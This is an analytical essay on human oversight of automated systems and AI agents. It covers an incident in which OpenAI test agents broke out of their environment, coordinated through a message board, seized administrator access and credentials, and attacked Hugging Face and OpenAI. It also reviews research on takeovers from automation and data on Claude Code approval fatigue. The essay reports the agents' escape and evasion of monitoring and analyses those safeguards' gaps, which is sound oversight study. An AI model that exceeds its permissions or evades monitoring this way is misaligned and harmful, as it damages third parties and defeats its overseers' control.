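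The responders did not need to think serious harm was likely to justify stopping the run. If wrongly letting it continue were 100 times as bad as stopping it needlessly (an invented figure), stopping would be the better choice whenever the chance of serious harm was above about 1%. Interrupting a test wastes some computing time and delays some research, whereas an attack on another company harms people who never agreed to take part. The responders should have stopped the run unless it was clearly safe, but they probably asked only whether it was clearly dangerous.

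Even so, stopping one run on 27 June would probably not have been enough. Agents had gained high-level access to the service the day before, and other work in the research environment depended on the same service. OpenAI would also have had to find out why the agents were behaving this way and keep the tests paused until it knew.

### The repair and the restart

The alert of 5 July produced a much stronger response. The internal service had failed late the previous day after heavy use by agents. Responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI reported the main flaw to the software's developer on 6 July.

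According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at this time about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Yet some of the people working for them, the responders of 27 June, had identified the board eight days earlier. Without this information, the leaders could easily have seen the incident as a break-in through faulty software that the repair had fixed, rather than the work of a group of agents that would look for another way out.

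The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or what that person knew. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and the new message board appeared later that day. The repair had blocked the agents' old methods but lasted less than two days.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring was inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the test. This criticism is fair for 11 to 13 July, but less so for 27 June and 5 July, when monitoring did produce alerts and later decisions let the danger continue.

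### Detection on 19 July

The agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face, and the alert that finally led to the discovery came from the attack on OpenAI. The monitoring tool reported unusual account activity there at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At first, responders had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face. They found the connection on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI, the discovery might have taken longer.

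Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC. A response time of five and a half hours would be quick for many ordinary computer faults, but in that time agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. The alert could still limit further damage, but the main critical event, the intrusion into Hugging Face, had ended six days earlier.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The Next Web makes a stronger claim in its headline, that the signals could have prevented the breach. Prevention is plausible but uncertain, because the agents recovered quickly from the repair in early July.

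Hindsight also makes these signals look clearer than they were. OpenAI's account describes the alerts that turned out to matter but omits how many others its staff received and correctly dismissed during the same weeks. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate the alerts' positive predictive value or judge whether responders had alarm fatigue. Independent evidence is limited too. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the May and June signals, the alert of 5 July and the response on 19 July.

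### OpenAI's claim about its production safeguards

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its customer products would have identified the activity as unsafe. It had switched off or left out some of these safeguards to measure what the models could do without restrictions. The evidence for OpenAI's claim differs from one safeguard to another.

The first is a system that detects and blocks dangerous cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI says it would have flagged the models' high-risk responses in ExploitGym, which is plausible because ExploitGym consists of such tasks. But a system that flags hacking in general would also flag agents that were doing the test properly, so it would have either stopped the test or produced many alerts about permitted behaviour. OpenAI's claim therefore doesn't show that the system would have singled out the moment when agents left the test environment.

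OpenAI also instructs its programming agents to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, these instructions and the software around the production agent reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its former level. This reduction is impressive, but it concerns prevention, not detection, and may still leave some risk when many agents work at once. According to Forlini, about 700 agents took part in the attack. If the reduction had applied equally to all of them, about seven would still have taken part, and when agents share discoveries, only one needs to succeed. This is a rough estimate, and a group that small might not have found a way through.

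The evidence that alerts can detect dangerous actions comes mainly from OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks actions requiring special permission before they take effect. If an action is risky, the reviewer either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI ran the reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This tested the reviewer directly on the relevant behaviour, and flagging most of a long series of dangerous actions gives people several chances to intervene.

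However, OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer flagged. Without that figure, we can't tell whether responders would have received a useful warning or hundreds of false ones, as the base-rate calculation shows. A test on recorded actions also can't show how the agents would have behaved after being blocked. They might have given up, or looked for actions that the reviewer didn't recognise as dangerous.

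The monitors OpenAI introduced after the incident examine the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be right, but OpenAI built the monitors knowing what had happened, and monitors built that way usually perform better on the past incident than on the next one.

These claims are mainly about what the machines would have detected or prevented. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI's staff received an alert, linked it to the right test and let the run continue. Another alert a day or so before the intrusion would have helped only if people had responded differently.

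OpenAI's new system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page people at any hour. Staff can end the experiment themselves, and OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also developing a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds, and is clarifying who may pause activity and who may approve a restart.

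Under the new rule, staff pause a run when in doubt, whereas on 27 June the run continued despite their doubts. If staff had applied the rule on 19 July, with 30 minutes for notification and 30 for the decision, they would have paused the runs by about 13:03 UTC, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. False alarms could make the rule hard to keep, because every alert that staff cannot resolve interrupts someone's research. OpenAI has not published how often alerts prove harmless, but if most do, staff may begin to call them false after a quick look.

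## Situation awareness: understanding the problem in time to take over

OpenAI's staff traced the alert of 27 June to the right test but let the run continue, probably because they did not fully understand what the agents were doing. A supervisor who notices a problem must work out what it means and what will happen next, and someone who has only been watching is poorly prepared to do this. People who must take over a task from automation perform worse at it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem and usually attribute it to a loss of situation awareness.

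### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divides situation awareness into three levels. The accountant who watches an AI agent pay invoices would need all three to stop a fraud:

- Level 1 is perceiving the relevant facts. The accountant sees that a regular supplier's bank details changed this morning.
- Level 2 is understanding what the facts mean. The supplier never announced a change, so someone may be impersonating it.
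- Level 3 is anticipating what comes next. The agent will send £80,000 to the new account at 3 p.m.

An accountant who stops at level 1 notices that the bank details have changed but will still let the payment through. One who suspects fraud but wrongly thinks the payment is due tomorrow will act too late. An alert that bank details have changed gives the accountant only level 1, who must still work out that the change may be fraud and how soon the money will leave.

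Supervisors also need to know what the machine is doing. In a 2000 presentation, Endsley gave the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example of a crew that did not know. The crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses less than 900 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have come down almost four times as fast as they intended.

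### The navigation experiment

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether a loss of awareness explains poor takeovers. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. The researchers varied how much control people kept over the decisions, then made the expert system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept, and intermediate levels of automation seemed to preserve awareness better than full automation.

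Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including that people had stopped paying attention, as in the experiments on vigilance and complacency, or that the automation had changed the feedback they received. The results most strongly supported a shift from active to passive processing. People who choose a route themselves have to compare the alternatives, so they know afterwards why one was better, while people who read the computer's choice may see the same facts without working through them. This suggests that the main loss was at level 2, understanding, although passive readers may also take in fewer facts.

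If this explanation is right, making supervisors look at the screen more often will only partly solve the problem, because they also need a reason to think about what they see.

### More automation and worse recovery

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on this question, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the machine did more of the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, or did any of these more independently.

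For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the result. The correlation is +1 if every increase in automation raised the result, −1 if every increase lowered it, and 0 if there was no consistent trend. The table shows the averages.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
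| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved routine performance but made recovery from a breakdown worse. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall.

These correlations measure how consistent the trends were, not how large, so a designer cannot tell from −0.34 whether people recovered half a second or half a minute later. The experiments also disagreed, especially about awareness. Endsley and Kiris's results gave −0.84 for both awareness and recovery, among the strongest negative trends, while four experiments found no effect on awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, awareness tended to rise with automation (+0.60), as did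 workload (+0.80). Onnasch and colleagues therefore treat the link between lost awareness and poor recovery with caution.

Their most interesting result is that the trade-off was much sharper in six experiments where the degree of automation rose from analysing information to choosing what to do. In these, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery after a breakdown. The recovery figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured recovery.

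*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result from an experiment on weapon release. A computer located and identified targets, and pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to fire than when the computer did everything. If choosing the action keeps people prepared, human-on-the-loop supervision has a built-in disadvantage, because the machine chooses and the person can only object.

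### Whether these results apply to complex work

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect.

Drawing on studies of professional operators in realistic plant simulators, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that findings of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces. They agree with Charles Perrow, who wrote about accidents in complex technology, that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just degree. They consider a complex system's behaviour essentially unpredictable because it emerges from many interacting parts. They would rather develop design principles from evidence about complex workplaces than deduce them from a general model.

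Plant operators have colleagues, written procedures and years of training, whereas a student in an experiment may have one display and a task learned that morning. When one automatic function fails, the operators can also learn about the plant from many other instruments. These resources could compensate for much of the awareness that automation takes away, but a plant's complexity could also make the loss worse, because there is more to understand when something goes wrong.

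Kaber raised a different concern, about the inconsistent trends in individual experiments and how useful the model is to designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying some aspects of the model and elaborating others can meet some of these concerns. That is a reasonable defence against Kaber, but it does not resolve Jamieson and Skraaning's objection, because a better model of simple tasks may still fail in a power plant. The experiments justify expecting some trade-off when a machine takes over decisions, but not predicting its size for a particular control room or assuming that every extra step of automation will make recovery worse there.

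### Time to take the controls and time to understand

Takeover time can mean how long a person needs to take the controls and act, or how long they need to understand the situation well enough to act correctly. The first is easier to measure, but it can make a supervisor seem ready before they are. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that regaining awareness takes time, which a sudden automation failure may not allow.

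The driving-simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual driving with Level 2 driving, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Automation had no consistent effect on how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, but drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when supervising than when driving by hand, and had less time left before a collision. Most drivers anticipated hazards when driving by hand.

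Part of this delay may have been physical, since the drivers' hands were off the wheel. But even a short delay for thought can cause a crash. Suppose a driver at 70 mph sees a stationary car 100 metres ahead. The driver's car covers about 31 metres every second and needs about 61 metres to stop under hard braking. A driver who brakes after one second stops about 8 metres short. A driver who waits another second to see whether the automation will brake hits the stationary car at more than 40 mph.

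### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments on a situation much like this one, in which 106 drivers supervised a car with highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

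The researchers' reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The researchers also explicitly instructed drivers about the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. With a sample of that size, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%.

These drivers had looked at the obstacle, and most of them presumably recognised it. They seem to have failed at level 3, because they expected the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues conclude that an engaged driver must understand the need to act, and that looking at the threat or holding the wheel is not enough. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017), which Trent Victor co-wrote, had already suggested a mechanism. It describes driving as prediction, in which the brain continually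 tries to reduce the difference between what it expects and what it senses. A driver who expects the car to brake has no strong reason for alarm on seeing an obstacle. That reason comes late, when the car has not started to brake as expected.

These drivers had been told that the car had limits, but thirty minutes of faultless driving may have influenced them more, because everything they had seen suggested that it would cope.

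The crash rate on public roads could be quite different, because people on a test track may assume that the organisers would keep them safe, and some may have thought a garbage bag was not worth swerving for. These doubts affect the 28% crash rate more than the basic finding. A camera that checks the driver's eyes would not have flagged the drivers who crashed, so it cannot establish that a supervisor is ready. In terms of the formula for a catch, even if all 76 drivers noticed the obstacle, only 72% avoided it.

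### Air France flight 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had minutes to respond, rather than the seconds the test-track drivers had, but never understood what was wrong. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic early the next morning, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using recorders that searchers recovered almost two years after the crash.

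The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier. The co-pilot in the right seat was the flying pilot, and a more experienced co-pilot in the left seat was the monitoring pilot. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. At high altitude the margin before a stall is small, so pulling the nose up can soon cause one.

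| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft and displays | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Automatic thrust also disconnects, and the stall warning soon sounds twice, briefly | The flying pilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | Speed displays are wrong | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 13 to 20 seconds | A screen lists several faults, but not that the speeds disagree | The monitoring pilot reads out the messages in a disorganised way |
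| 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing | The monitoring pilot has asked for a descent; the flying pilot lowers the nose too little |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously | The flying pilot selects full thrust and raises the nose again |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stops | The captain returns |
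| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The stall warning starts again | The flying pilot has lowered the nose |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea | |

The flying pilot took the controls almost at once, so judged by speed alone, the takeover was excellent. But the useful time was much shorter than four minutes. Within a minute, the aircraft had left the conditions in which it could fly safely. The BEA thought that by about two minutes, only an extremely determined crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered.

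### Which level of awareness failed

The crew quickly perceived part of the problem, as the disconnection alerted them immediately and both pilots soon commented on the speeds. But they never connected the lost speeds with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and none of the three pilots identified the stall. They also failed to anticipate that such a steep climb would use up the aircraft's speed. The main failure was therefore at level 2, and it made anticipation almost impossible.

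The stall warning is harder to classify. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but no pilot mentioned it. The pilots may not have taken it in, because another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it began, or they may have heard it and not believed it. In earlier incidents of this kind, almost every crew that heard the stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant.

The flying pilot may have believed the aircraft was going too fast. He said he had the impression they had speed, and he reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. One of the fault messages gave a maximum speed and no minimum. He may also have taken the shaking of the stalling aircraft for a sign of excessive speed, since his training had associated shaking with both stalling and excessive speed. The BEA could only infer his thoughts from the recordings, and some of his actions, such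 as selecting full thrust, would fit an attempt to escape a stall.

Other displays probably reinforced the confusion. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot which way to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times and sometimes showed that the pilot should raise the nose. The stall warning was worse, because it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots and the computers rejected the readings of the wings' angle to the air. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by raising the nose, which silenced it.

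The captain's return shows how little experience helps without context. He had almost 11,000 flying hours, but he had missed the first minute and a half of the emergency. When he came back, the aircraft was near its former cruising altitude and falling. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and tried everything. To diagnose the problem, he needed to ask what had happened and in what order, but there was no time. A remote supervisor who receives an urgent alert from one of many vehicles could be in much the same position.

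### Whether automation caused the crash

Flight 447 is a standard example of the out-of-the-loop problem, and automation did contribute to the crash. The autopilot's disconnection surprised the pilots, who had little idea why it had happened. The flight controls also changed at the same time, removing the protection against stalling. The flying pilot may not have fully realised this, and may still have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

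However, the crew was still paying attention. The pilots had been discussing the weather and had changed course to avoid it two minutes earlier. The flying pilot had been worried about the clouds ahead for some time, which may have made his reaction more abrupt. Poor monitoring before the failure was the main problem in the Tempe crash, but it explains little here.

The earlier incidents are even stronger evidence against blaming automation alone. In those cases too, the automatic systems disconnected and the crews did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Yet the aircraft stayed close to their flight paths, so a sudden handover was not enough to cause a crash. On flight 447, the flying pilot also kept raising the nose. If he had held the aircraft's attitude and thrust roughly steady, the crew would probably have had correct speeds again within about a minute, even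 without understanding the fault.

A lack of training better explains that response. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude, so they had never properly learned the skill, rather than losing it through disuse. Automation still contributed indirectly, because airline pilots do not normally fly by hand at cruising altitude, and the co-pilots' simulator sessions had not given them that practice.

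The BEA also described weaknesses in how the crew worked together. The captain left without giving clear instructions for crossing the storm area and had implicitly made the less experienced co-pilot his deputy. After the disconnection, the monitoring pilot increasingly took the lead, but nobody formally changed the roles. At one point he took over the controls and the flying pilot took them back almost immediately, but neither announced it.

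The organisations involved had known that the probes could ice up. Airbus and Air France had decided to fit a different model, and the first aircraft received it on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had considered the problem and decided not to make the change mandatory. Better probes might have prevented the sequence, however poorly prepared the crew were.

Automation is therefore one cause among several, and its clearest fault was the information it gave the crew when it handed over the controls. The computers detected that the speeds disagreed and changed the flight controls in response. They displayed the consequences, such as the lost protections, but no message that clearly identified the cause. Such a message would have given the crew the understanding they lacked and pointed them to the right procedure. It might still have failed, because even a stall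 warning with a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall" did not help them recognise the stall.

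## Supervising AI agents: approving each step or interrupting

Pilots train for years before they have to take over from an autopilot, but people who use a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, usually start supervising it the first day they use it, while trying to get their own work done. They can supervise it by approving each step or by interrupting it.

With step-by-step approval, the user is in the loop. The agent pauses before an action that could do damage, such as running a command, and waits for the user to allow or reject it. The user can instead stay on the loop by letting the agent act without asking, following its progress on the screen and interrupting when something looks wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows both, and Anthropic has published data on each.

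### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users chose full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without manual approval, more often as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose it in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, users chose it in over 40%.

Interruptions also became more common with experience. Anthropic counted them per turn, the stretch of work from a user's instruction until the agent stops, which typically lasts about 45 seconds. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

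Anthropic attributes the increase in interruptions among experienced users to a change in how they supervise. Users who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, because they can reject a bad action when the agent asks. Once they stop approving each action, they have to step in while the agent is working. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, they would presumably interrupt less, so the increase suggests that at least some of them monitor actively.

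The increase in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users monitor more closely than beginners do. If people interrupted only in sessions with full auto-approval, and all sessions had the same number of turns, new users would interrupt 5/20, or 25%, of the turns in those sessions, and experienced users at most 9/40, or about 22%. The change in settings alone could therefore explain the whole increase. The first assumption is extreme, because people who approve actions sometimes interrupt too. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the increase slight and points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

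Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Stopping a dangerous action was not a common reason, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

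The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how many critical events users catch. To calculate that, Anthropic would need to know how many dangerous actions the agent attempted and how many of them users stopped in time. A user who interrupts ten times to change a button's colour, then overlooks the deletion of a database, has a high interruption rate but has caught no critical events. The interruption rate can also change because the agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

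Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. These questions work as alerts and are particularly useful when the agent recognises that it may lack permission. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments, and an agent has no reason to ask when it is wrong but confident.

### Approval fatigue

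Step-by-step approval protects users only if they read the requests, though it looks safer than monitoring because nothing happens until the user agrees. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic suspects that many users have approval fatigue, approving requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones.

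A high approval rate is weak evidence that users approve requests without checking them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who judged every request perfectly would approve 99.9% of them. A user who approves 97% rejects 30 in 1,000, which may or may not include the dangerous one.

By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Many people who were nominally in the loop had therefore already stopped approving some or all of the agent's actions.

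### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic published an experiment in August 2026 that directly tested whether people catch dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a special test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, the AI model that can take the place of a human approver.

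The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, not 6. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise, which made the testers a poor backup.

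Testers also did worse as sessions went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance didn't change. The testers' decline resembles the vigilance decrement, although they did not have to watch continuously, because a prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it.

This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue with AI agents, but the decline may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts, so the testers who had already answered 50 may have been less careful from the start.

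Fatigue also explains only a small part of the misses. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had kept rejecting commands at their early rate, they would have rejected about 179 instead of 143. Most testers who missed the dangerous command probably didn't read it properly, didn't recognise the danger or didn't care.

### Whether real users would do better

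Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode, in which the classifier replaces the human approver, the default for most individual and team customers. Auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, and Anthropic reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, recounts that before the company published its evaluations, an Anthropic employee told him the risks with auto mode were far lower than with an average human reviewer. She may already have seen the results. Still, Anthropic built the classifier and reported the comparison, and its article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious their danger was.

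The testers also had no project of their own at stake, and people who could lose their own work have more reason to read a prompt. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The swapped command may also have looked out of place. In real work, dangerous commands often arise from the task itself. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of a project's code). The agent then tried to delete the shared copies. Such a command may be harder to recognise than one unrelated to the work.

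Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers rejected, so it's unclear whether they were unable to recognise danger or merely reluctant to object. If they rejected 3% of harmless prompts, roughly the share of all prompts that Claude Code's users reject, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, which is poor. If they rejected only 0.1%, their sensitivity was about 2, the same as the accountant's in the earlier example, and their main problem was a strict criterion.

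Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These users did have something to lose, but they had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in skill or the kind of work they did. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. The comparison supports the direction of the experimental result but can't confirm its size.

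There is little independent evidence. Anthropic commissioned two outside companies, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, to test the classifier against attacks, but describes no comparison with human approvers in either test. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, outside researchers who tested an earlier version found that it missed many risky actions when the user's permission was ambiguous. No independent group seems to have repeated the test on people.

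A typical user's approval therefore probably gives much less protection than the classifier. Real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match it. But in March, Anthropic conceded that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if people read more carefully when they know an action is important. They may well do so, but the experiment did not test it. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, although the published data cover only Claude Code.

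### What the experiment leaves open about monitoring

The testers had to answer a question about each action before it took effect, so they were in the loop. The 13.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many dangerous actions people catch when they are on the loop.

On-the-loop supervision could be worse than step-by-step approval at stopping dangerous actions, because users aren't asked about each action and have to spot the dangerous one in a stream of others. By then, the agent may already have completed it. But users who don't have to answer dozens of harmless prompts may have more attention left for anything odd, which could make this kind of supervision better. Researchers could test this by planting dangerous actions in sessions that users only monitor, but there seems to be no published experiment that does so.

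### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests for permission to carry out an individual action. The difference makes sense because a plan describes the agent's intentions in ordinary language, and the user reads it before work begins. A plan can also reveal a harmful sequence of actions that would look acceptable one at a time.

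However, the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger. Rejecting a plan takes little effort, and many users probably do it because they prefer a different approach. To measure detection, researchers would have to plant dangers in plans and count how many of them users notice.

Even a user who reads a plan carefully depends on the agent to follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A plan may also be too general to reveal a problem. An accountant who approves a plan to pay all invoices due this month won't learn that one invoice is in a currency that has since been redenominated to remove three zeros. Reviewing plans is probably best for correcting the agent's aims, while errors in carrying them out require another check.

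### Finding errors in an agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find such errors. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows a running record of its steps and lets users edit its plan, approve important actions or take over the browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

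In the opening study, participants supervised three tasks at the same time and could intervene while the agent worked. One in nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes. The hardest task was calculating how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six participants did not notice the estimate, and the other three noticed it but still did not arrive at the correct answer.

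Chance also affected what participants learned. Only two participants learned that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. The agent asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

In another study, participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

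| Type of summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because it can show that the agent visited a sensible website without showing that it misread the page. But each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences.

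The researchers then built a new display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record of the agent's work. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the new display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the standard one, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. Going by their published averages, participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The difference came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct answers with the new display.

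When people using the new display found an error, they took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 seconds with the standard display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6. With so few participants, both differences are uncertain, and the time difference could be due to chance. If the confidence effect is real, it is worrying, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer is less likely to check it again.

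These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they had an easier job in some ways. Checking was their only task, they had about five minutes for each answer, and they could search the web. Errors were also common, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. The last two studies concerned work that was already finished, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

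### Auditing, monitoring and steering

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes similar difficulties in scientific work. They distinguish between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring the agent while it runs, and steering it beforehand with instructions and limits. Their examples come from a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well agents do ordinary research tasks.

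One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then combine them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted range, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

Auditing can find such errors, but it takes a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. For most questions of this kind, finding the answer by hand would be quicker than checking the whole record.

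Monitoring adds time pressure, so Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few informative cues instead of everything the agent does. A researcher in the laboratory used one such cue in a task on how flies walk. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so when one of two lines on a graph rises, the other should fall. If it doesn't, the researcher can see at a glance that something has gone wrong.

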